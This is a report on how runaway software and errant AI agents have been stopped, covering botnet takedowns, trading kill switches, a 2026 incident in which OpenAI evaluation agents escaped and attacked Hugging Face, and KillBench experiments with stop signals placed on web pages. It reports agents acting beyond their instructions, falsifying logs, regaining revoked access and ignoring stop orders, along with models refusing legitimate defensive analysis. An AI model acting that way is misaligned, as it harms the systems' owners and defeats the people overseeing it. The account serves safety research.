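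Limiting how many machines one command can stop would contain the damage from a forgery, as the limits on British smart-meter commands do. On railways, distance limited the damage because a forger had to be within radio range of the trains or the network. A stop service that reaches AI agents over the internet has no such limit unless its designers add one. But if each command can halt only 100 agents and staff can send one command a minute, stopping a fleet of 100,000 takes nearly 17 hours. An emergency procedure for lifting the limit would avoid the delay, but an attacker would try to use it too.

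Logging adds the least delay, provided that the machine stops first and writes the record afterwards. If it must write the record first, a full disk could block the stop. Logs don't prevent forged commands, but they can help to find whoever sent them. They can also reveal blocked commands if the sender and the machine keep separate logs. A stop command that appears in the sender's log but not in the machine's never arrived, and several in a row would be a reason to check whether someone is blocking the channel.

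## Malicious and runaway software: how outsiders have halted it

In 2011, American investigators got a court's permission to send forged stop commands to a botnet, a network of infected computers that one operator controls over the internet. The computers belong to people who usually don't know about the infection. Breaking into someone else's computer is generally a crime, even to clean it, so investigators need a court's authority or the owner's consent.

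### Coreflood, 2011

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed and had infected more than two million computers, according to *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. On 12 April 2011 the government seized five of the botnet's servers under search warrants. A temporary restraining order from the federal court in Connecticut allowed it to run a substitute server. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the substitute for instructions, the server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command.

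The U.S. *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that Coreflood check-ins from American computers fell by nearly 90% in ten days. Check-ins also fell by more than 75% in other countries, where computers did not receive the stop command. Coreflood could no longer update itself anywhere, so antivirus companies caught up with it. Most of the American decline would therefore probably have happened without the command. The FBI had also notified more victims in the United States than abroad, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

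The command gave victims time to respond. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program was no longer running, staff could investigate and make repairs without rushing to stop a data leak.

Permanently removing Coreflood required a separate command, which the FBI sent only to victims who had agreed in writing. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the FBI had issued about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm. By then the botnet had shrunk by 95%, and an FBI agent credited this largely to notifying victims, according to Threatpost (2011).

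Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that Coreflood was an old botnet and, unlike many newer ones, didn't authenticate its commands. The FBI was able to stop it because of this flaw, the same kind that let strangers stop Polish trains.

### Emotet, Exchange and PlugX

Emotet spread through spam and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. Authorities from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They identified about 1.6 million infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States.

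The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, which draws on an affidavit for a US search warrant, says that foreign police replaced a file on servers in their own countries. Infected computers were due to download the replacement in a routine update. The new file cut them off from Emotet's operators but left other malware in place. HKCERT (2021) reported that German police used the same infrastructure on 25 April to uninstall Emotet itself.

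Emotet came back in November. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new copies on computers it already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). The new Emotet botnet was small at first. The police had removed the old copies and arrested two people, but the rest of the gang still had the program and a partner willing to spread it.

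Even without a partner, software that copies itself can recover from a stop that misses a few machines. Suppose a program runs on 100,000 computers, an outsider removes 95% of the copies, and the other 5,000 double every week. The program regains its old size in

log₂(100,000 ÷ 5,000) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 weeks.

Even if 99% of its copies were removed, the program would still recover in 6.6 weeks. Closing the route it spreads through would do more, because the surviving copies could not multiply.

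In early 2021, hackers broke into servers running Exchange, Microsoft's email software, and installed web shells, small programs that let them return. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained. On 13 April the FBI made servers delete one hacking group's remaining shells under an order authorized by a Houston magistrate, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The operation did not repair the flaw in Exchange or look for other malware, according to the Justice Department (2021), so servers were still exposed to another break-in if their owners did nothing further. The FBI said it had removed shells from as many systems "as it was able to", but did not say how many attempts had failed.

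Hackers working for the Chinese government used a version of the PlugX malware to spy on computers around the world. Sekoia, a French security company, found that PlugX would delete itself on command, so the main difficulty was reaching the infected machines. The FBI tested the command to check that it did no other damage, and obtained nine warrants from the federal court in eastern Pennsylvania. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* explains that the FBI didn't tell the owners beforehand in case the hackers made adjustments.

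Elsewhere, each country had to decide for itself whether to remove PlugX remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in remote removal, and ten went ahead with it. The campaign reached 5,539 internet addresses. Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX* (2024) had put the number of infected addresses visible each day at 90,000 to 100,000, so the campaign probably reached only a small share of them. This version of PlugX also spreads on USB drives, and a command sent over the internet can't clean a drive that isn't plugged in. This is one reason why, as SecurityWeek noted, the worm may not disappear completely.

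### The takedowns of 2026

Some botnet operators have tried to avoid relying on a central server that police can seize. Computers infected with Sality passed instructions directly to one another, and Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, credits this design for the botnet's long survival. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike cut the infected machines off from Sality's operator while police in several countries acted against its web domains. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* mentions domain seizures but no court order covering CrowdStrike's action.

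CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) puts the number of infected machines at over 15,000 and attributes the operation's success to two weaknesses. Sality's network admitted unknown machines without authentication, and the operator had no practical way to update the copies already installed. The operation stopped new instructions from reaching the infected machines, but malware already on them remained active. One such program, which diverted cryptocurrency payments, may still be stealing from owners who haven't removed it.

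Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four separate command channels. CrowdStrike, Google and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation cut all four at once in May 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026). CrowdStrike told TechRadar that the operators could have rebuilt quickly if even one channel had survived. Backup channels are therefore most useful to an operator when outsiders don't coordinate their actions.

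A stop that the machine's owner can reverse does less harm if it is a mistake. In April 2026 the FBI reset American home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked, again with authorization from a court in eastern Pennsylvania. The FBI first tested its commands on the affected models, and the Justice Department said owners could undo the changes with the router's reset button. As with a local override on a smart meter, letting the owner reverse the stop is safe only when the owner isn't the wrongdoer.

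The latest operation, announced on 12 November 2026, targeted Gootloader, malware that criminals used to break into computers before selling the access to ransomware gangs. With court authorization, US agencies and their partners removed it from more than 100 servers and seized American web domains, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, gives Europol's count of 681 cleaned websites. The two figures may be compatible, since one server can host many sites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Cleaning the websites helps prevent new infections, but someone still has to find and clean the infected computers. Shadowserver is helping to identify them.

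### An accidental halt and a harmful cure

The best-known stop of this kind was unplanned and needed no warrant. WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that its code checked for an unregistered web domain. He bought the domain for £8.50 to monitor the attack, TechCentral reported. WannaCry went ahead only if the domain did not exist, so each new copy that found it shut itself down. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins's own account, describes the stop as accidental.

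Buying the domain protected computers that WannaCry had yet to encrypt, but did not recover files that were already encrypted. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that checked a different domain. Check Point registered that one too, and about one computer a second was soon contacting it. Registering domains would not have stopped a version without such a check. Outsiders can stop a program cheaply when its author has left a way to do so, as WannaCry's had, but it would be unwise to count on other authors doing the same.

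Software released to stop a worm can do more damage than expected. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Someone released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that when many computers on one network downloaded the patch at once, the traffic overwhelmed the network.

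Welchia brought web services on 50,000 US Navy computers to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was preparing to install it that week. The Department of Veterans Affairs had coped well with Blaster, but its network could not handle Welchia, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). Naraine (2003) reported in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* that in September the worm temporarily crippled the State Department's system for screening visa applicants.

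Nobody could recall the Welchia worm or limit where it went. The FBI's later operations avoided this problem by testing commands first and acting only on machines where a court or the owner had authorized it. An AI agent released to hunt down errant agents would carry a risk similar to Welchia's, particularly if it could copy itself.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Lawful software, such as trading programs, can also run out of control. These programs send orders to stock exchanges in fractions of a second, so a faulty one can lose large sums before anyone understands the fault.

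The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described the most famous case in a 2013 order against Knight Capital, a large American broker. Knight's staff had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server ran a disused function, which kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had gone through. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

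Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because those servers then began to run the old function too. Knight would have lost much less money if it had disconnected the whole system first and diagnosed it afterwards.

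### Blocking and cancelling orders

The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 was already in force and should have prevented this. It requires a broker to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to block any that exceed a set financial limit or look like mistakes. The broker has to control these checks itself, so that a client can't switch them off. One of the Knight accounts involved had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

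Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. The trading venue must also be able to cancel a firm's orders, for instance when a technical fault prevents the firm from doing so, or when the venue or a regulator has suspended the firm. Under their own rules, American exchanges have added kill switches that let them cancel a broker's open orders and refuse new ones.

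An exchange can halt an outside program because every order must pass through its gateway. It doesn't need to find the program's server, understand the fault or have the program accept a command. It also knows which member sent each order, and members accept its rules when they join, so it doesn't have to get a court's permission first. This avoids several steps that slow botnet takedowns.

But cancelling an order does not undo a completed trade. After Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the losses on the rest. Stopping a firm's orders by mistake can also lose it money. If a firm has bought shares and the exchange cancels the order meant to protect it against a fall in their price, the firm could lose money if the price drops.

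A more recent case shows both the value and the limits of these controls. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and that the rest went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. The controls and the cancellation kept the sales to about 0.3% of the mistaken order, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

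### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

An errant AI agent could run as thousands of copies, as botnets do, and one faulty instruction could mislead them all. Agents also rely on shared infrastructure, so the hosts and police forces that worked together against Emotet could do the same against a criminal's agents. But the FBI's PlugX warrants covered more than four months, while Knight lost its money in 45 minutes. A mechanism for stopping an agent that fast has to be in place beforehand, as it is at an exchange.

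The comparison with botnets is weaker for command channels, because an agent can work for hours on its original instructions. Investigators stopped Coreflood by answering its requests for instructions, and CrowdStrike isolated Sality by blocking such requests. Cutting an agent off from its operator, however, may leave it running unless outsiders can also block its access to a model.

Agents may also adapt during a takedown. Sality had the same weaknesses for two decades, and even PlugX could change only if the hackers behind it noticed the operation in time. An agent that lost its server might try to rent another without waiting for a person, so the target could change while outsiders were still obtaining the next warrant. None of the takedowns above involved software that could do this.

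The exchange is a good model for actions that must pass through a gateway. A bank could limit an agent's spending much as a broker limits a trading program's orders, whatever AI model the agent uses. The bank would first need to know which payments came from agents, unless it applied the same limit to everyone. An agent that sends fraudulent messages has no single gateway to pass through, because it can move to another email provider when one closes its account.

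## Errant AI agents: what incident reports say about stopping them

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to stop an attack by AI agents that could change their plans as they went. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two of its models when agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked from records that OpenAI gave them.

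### How Hugging Face shut the agents out

The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July, and by early Sunday they had administrator-level access to a cluster of its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI tools with connecting the warning signs and exposing the attack. The company was more self-critical in its later timeline, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several security tools had raised alerts, but these did not get a high enough priority, so staff had no overall picture during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the tools made the connection late. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

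Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. It also closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have the agents locked out of a customer's rented environment that they had been using as a base. The agents' last action that Hugging Face could recover took place at 14:14 UTC that Monday, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That was about 58 hours after the agents first extracted data.

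Hugging Face was able to do all this without knowing whose agents they were because it only had to control its own machines and ask one other company for help. This is good evidence that a victim can halt an attack by AI agents on its own systems without cooperation from the agents' operator.

The lockout would be stronger evidence if most of the agents had still been running when it happened. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of them stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and that the most important coordinators of the attack were all gone by early that day. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some external process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The largest halt in the attack may therefore have been accidental. According to noze's figures, Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July and 1,130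 from the last 14 hours, on 13 July, which is about a quarter of the hourly rate. The lockout still mattered, since the remaining agents were copying private source code early on 13 July.

The agents that Hugging Face locked out did not treat the lockout as an order to stop. Wijk and colleagues describe the recorded reasoning of three of them. One attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Another considered obtaining a new credential, then also waited. The third told the other agents that the credential no longer worked. An agent can mistake a deliberate cut-off for an ordinary outage, and an agent built to be persistent will wait or try another way in.

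### Orders from other agents

Nobody outside is known to have asked the agents to stop. The agents did give each other orders, and often obeyed them. One agent asked the rest to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, and others waited for its permission to go on. Another agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that it resumed after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

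These orders had no authority behind them. The agents couldn't reliably tell sensible instructions from harmful ones, and they were inconsistent about which they followed. One agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. A few refused to take part in the attack, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

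An outsider who had posted a convincing request to halt might therefore have slowed the attack, though this is speculation. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. That should make them harder to recruit into an attack, but also less likely to obey a stranger who asks them to stop one.

### Why it took until 20 July to find the operator

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it wrote that the agents might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong. The agents had reached Hugging Face through other people's accounts and public services, so their traffic did not lead straight back to OpenAI.

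OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating what it still thought was a separate internal problem, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

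Hugging Face also reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. If it already had that evidence on 17 July, a fuller conversation that day might have identified the operator three days sooner.

As Chocron and colleagues had warned, the victim did not have the records that identified the agents. OpenAI had them but had no reason to search them, because it believed its agents were confined.

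Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026), in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, recommend verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. These would help with agents that behave properly, but agents using stolen credentials are unlikely to present their own identifiers. They also propose that the major model and cloud companies form an exchange to detect and disrupt agents that carry out cyberattacks, which fits this case better. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection as soon as they compared credentials, and an exchange could make such comparisons routine.

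### Six more days inside OpenAI

The delay mattered because Hugging Face's lockout protected only Hugging Face. Agents stayed active inside OpenAI, where no outside party could reach them, and turned to OpenAI's own research systems. The dates and times in OpenAI's technical report show how long each stage took.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First data extracted from Hugging Face, 11 July | Last recovered action there, 13 July | 58 hours |
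| Last recovered action there, 13 July | OpenAI's security alert, 19 July | Almost 6 days |
| OpenAI's security alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation, 19 July | OpenAI reports the model family shut down, 23 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation, 19 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, 29 July | 10 days |

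In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of a server. At 17:34 UTC one of them solved a task from the original test. Responders began stopping the evaluation three minutes later.

Besides stopping the runs, responders had to remove what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping agents without disabling their keys can therefore make it easier for later agents to regain access.

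OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy. It reported that all work involving the research model's family had shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version) from the same family, which it had only just identified. The checkpoint had little traffic, so it may have done no harm. But if OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version on its own computers, an outsider could hardly have confirmed that the stop was complete.

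### The stops that OpenAI decided against

Almost six days passed before the alert, which suggests that OpenAI mainly needed better detection. Its monitoring was inadequate, as *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concluded. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

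Yet staff had seen warning signs well before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same kind of evaluation that later caused the attack. They found that agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

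OpenAI intervened a week later, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. OpenAI let cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

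The stop on 5 July worked, but the restart undid it. OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the incident did not understand the significance of the message board. They treated the event as a break-in with a known entry point, so they thought closing it was enough. An engineer who shuts down a plant because of high pressure would want to know why the pressure rose before starting it again. The incident at OpenAI happened because the agents persisted with tasks that were sometimes impossible, and that had not changed when they were restarted.

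### When commercial models refuse to help

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, far too many to read by hand in an emergency. It first tried leading commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days and did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

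The refusals hindered the investigation, but Hugging Face did not say that they delayed the lockout. Safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol also slowed Wijk and colleagues, whom OpenAI had invited into its offices, when they began analysing the agents' records. This continued until OpenAI gave them access without the cybersecurity filters.

A model provider can't easily tell a victim from an attacker, since both may submit the same commands. If it helped anyone who claimed to be under attack, attackers would make that claim. Checking people in advance is better, and after the attack OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. A company that applies during an attack may not get access in time. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines. That advice depends on open-weight models, which helped the defenders here but also make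 some errant agents harder to stop.

### OpenAI's new shutdown rules

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its research. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

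The second rule changes what happens when responders are unsure. In June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false before letting the run continue. They could not have shown this, because the agents were probing other systems. The rule would therefore have led to a pause if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe.

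It would also have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, so the teams would have had to pause the evaluation by about 12:33. The agents' next action in OpenAI's timeline for that day was at 14:43. Even so, half an hour is a long time for software that works this fast, and frequent false alarms could make staff quicker to dismiss a real one.

OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the break-in, and it had improved its monitors for the investigation to spot exactly these kinds of behaviour. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert to prevent the break-in.

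Other measures were unfinished when OpenAI published its plans on 26 August 2026. It was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent, and a system to end an evaluation automatically if the people it paged did not answer. OpenAI called fully automatic shutdown for severe cases an "end goal" and gave no date for it. It had already paused some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

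All these controls are for OpenAI's staff. They should shorten the time between an alert and a halt, but they don't give a victim a way to demand a pause. A company in Hugging Face's position would still have to work out that the agents were OpenAI's and then persuade OpenAI to act.

### Agents run by companies, hackers and ordinary users

Makers can sometimes stop agents that work for a hostile operator. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. Covino and colleagues note that people directed this campaign, although the agents did most of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days. The group could not prevent this because its agents depended on Anthropic's servers. A few of the break-ins had succeeded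 by then, and the group could still move to an open-weight model.

A later Anthropic case involved no hostile operator. During a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to break out of its isolated environment, and it did. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an email that the model sent, as the test had asked it to. An agent trying to avoid being stopped would be unlikely to report its escape.

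In March 2026 Meta confirmed that an AI agent had posted advice on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer who was using the agent. An employee followed the advice, which exposed sensitive data for about two hours to colleagues who should not have had access. Stopping the agent would not have ended the exposure, because the agent had already finished its work. The people responding had to correct the access settings.

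Ordinary users usually notice a problem by watching the damage happen. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her own agent to her email and told it to check with her before acting. It began deleting messages anyway. Yue wrote on X that she told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer it was running on and ended the program there. She thought the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed a long history to save space. She was able to stop it within minutes because she was the operator and the computer was nearby.

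In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin found out only afterwards, so he had no chance to stop the agent. It wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. In response, Replit separated test databases from live ones, so that a similar mistake would do less harm even if nobody noticed it in time.

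The case closest to the position of an outside party is that of Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs. In February 2026 he rejected a contribution from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him. He could keep the agent's code out of the project but could not switch off the agent or find out who ran it. The operator later contacted him anonymously. By Shambaugh's account, the operator had left the agent running for six days after the post and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

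### Who supplies the evidence

OpenAI is the main source for how it stopped its own agents. It limited the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues to events between 26 June and 13 July, so they could not examine the six days before the alert or the shutdown that followed. Their remit also excluded the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that the text mentions any removal important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their editorial decisions.

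The records also have weaknesses. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified some entries showing which commands they ran. The cases they found were small experiments meant to fool the test's automatic scoring, not human readers. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors used. Both findings can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they caught it making errors.

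Much less is on record about other incidents. METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Like other collections of incidents, this one can't show how often attempts to stop agents succeed. Companies also have reasons to publish cases they handled well, though OpenAI disclosed several embarrassing mistakes.

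Companies may not have to report such incidents. Covino and colleagues think the July attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the laws of California, Illinois and New York, so the public learned about it mostly because the two companies chose to publish. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Those investigations would be more useful for judging stop mechanisms if they covered the response as well as the agents' behaviour. They would need to record when someone first noticed the problem, when someone decided to act and when the last copy stopped.

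## Experiments on halting AI agents with outside signals

As far as anyone knows, no outsider asked the agents in the Hugging Face attack to stop, so the incident can't show whether they would have obeyed. Researchers can test this directly by giving an agent a task, putting a stop signal where the agent will read it, and counting how often the agent halts.

An outside party can send this kind of signal with little effort. A website owner only has to put text on a page, and doesn't need access to the agent or to know who runs it.

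### How KillBench works

The most direct test is KillBench (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026). In it, the defender acts as a website owner who can change the site's pages but can't see or alter anything inside visiting agents.

The researchers gave web agents 550 harmful requests. Of these, 250 covered bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation. The other 300 asked the agents to collect personal data, write divisive posts or scan websites for security weaknesses. They used a separate set of 250 benign tasks to measure the effect on harmless agents.

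The experiments used four agent configurations. The default agent worked from the text of web pages, and the multimodal agent could also use images. A third had operator instructions to ignore stop signals. These three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.3 and two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. The fourth ran on an "uncensored" Qwen model, altered so that it seldom refuses harmful requests.

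Each signal was a single text that the researchers used for every task and model, placing it on the second page of each run. They compared four kinds:

- a legal notice, which warns automated visitors that they have no permission to be there;
- a false system message, which imitates an order from the agent's own platform;
- a nonsense string, which a computer search had found to make one particular model refuse;
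- a learned signal, which an algorithm picked from many AI-written candidates by trying them on several agents.

KillBench counts a halt only if the agent refuses to continue when it first sees the signal, or one step later, and then does no more work on the task. The halt rate leaves out runs in which the agent had already refused the request on its own:

halt rate = halts ÷ (all runs − earlier refusals).

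In the best result, the multimodal agent on Grok 4.3 refused 26 of the 550 requests before the signal could have any effect. The learned signal halted 514 of the remaining 524 runs, or about 98.1%.

An AI model labelled which steps were refusals. Its labels closely matched a person's on 100 of the steps (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

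### Which agents halted

The table shows the halt rate for each configuration, averaged over its models. The overall mean weights all 13 combinations of configuration and model equally.

| Signal | Default agent | Multimodal agent | Agent with orders to ignore signals | Uncensored agent | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned signal | 56.8% | 70.0% | 16.4% | 39.5% | 47.1% |
| False system message | 62.9% | 70.7% | 7.7% | 36.4% | 46.3% |
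| Legal notice | 29.6% | 36.7% | 6.9% | 0.2% | 22.6% |
| Nonsense string | 4.6% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% |

The means hide large differences between models. In the default configuration, the learned signal halted GPT-5.2 in 83% of runs, Grok 4.3 in 74%, Qwen 3.6 in 48% and Gemma 4 in 22%. The two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, were the least responsive, which is unfortunate because outsiders have fewer other ways to stop agents that run on them.

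The halt rate also varied by type of harm. The learned signal halted the default agent on Grok 4.3 in 73% of cybercrime runs but only 30% of runs that involved biased content.

Orders to ignore signals had the largest effect, cutting the learned signal's halt rate from 83% to 19% on GPT-5.2 and from 22% to 1% on Gemma 4. Some of the remaining halts may have had other causes, since GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the signal in about 90% of halts in the default configuration but only about 20% under orders to ignore signals. A malicious operator who expects such signals can therefore defeat most of them with almost no effort.

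The nonsense string halted just 14% of runs when Lee, Kim and Park tested it on the model they had built it for. It halted about 3% on a different model, and about 2% on the original model when they changed the type of harm. An outsider usually doesn't know which model an agent runs on, and so can't tailor a string to it.

Defenders may become better able to tell which model an agent runs on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that elicit revealing behaviour from attacking agents, and identified the model behind an agent about 90% of the time from 15 candidates. A defender could use this to choose the signal that works best on a given model. This would hardly be worthwhile for the nonsense string, which worked only 14% of the time even when perfectly matched to the model.

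### What a signal does to harmless agents

A useful stop signal has to stop errant agents and leave the others working. KillBench's learned signal did this poorly. On GPT-5.2, it halted 49.96% of harmful runs, averaged over the default, multimodal and signal-ignoring agents. But it also cut the success rate on benign tasks from 78.66% to 22.00%, a relative drop of about 72%.

How the researchers produced the signal helps explain this. According to an earlier version of the work, their algorithm rewarded texts that made agents refuse harmful requests and did not penalize texts that also made them refuse harmless ones. The text it selected does not distinguish between the two kinds of request.

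Some of the halts in the 49.96% figure would have happened without the signal, since GPT-5.2 finished only 37.8% of harmful runs when there was no signal. The nonsense string works almost like a placebo, so the halt rate after it gives a rough estimate of how many. That rate was about 6% for GPT-5.2, which suggests that the learned signal caused most of the halts that followed it.

Now take a website with 1,000 visiting agents, 10 of them malicious, and assume that they all behave like GPT-5.2 in these tests. The learned signal halts

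10 × 0.4996 ≈ 5 malicious agents

and costs

990 × (0.7866 − 0.2200) ≈ 560 benign tasks.

That is about 112 failed benign tasks for each malicious agent halted. If only half of the agents read the signal, it halts between two and three malicious agents and causes 280 benign tasks to fail, which is the same ratio. Showing the signal to more agents therefore does not make it more selective.

The ratio depends on what share of the visiting agents are malicious. If one in ten were, the site would lose about 10 benign tasks for each malicious agent halted, and the two numbers would be equal only if 53% were malicious. Such a signal makes sense on a page that no benign agent needs, such as an internal staff directory, or for a few hours during an attack. An online shop that put it on every page would turn away most of its customers' agents.

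KillBench was also easier for the defender than real conditions would be. The signal was always there to read, whereas a real agent might never open the right page, or might use software that removes the text. A halt in the test was also final, but a real operator can restart the agent or send it to another site. Text on a page is also not authenticated, so anyone able to post a comment might halt other people's agents, much as strangers halted Polish trains with forged signals.

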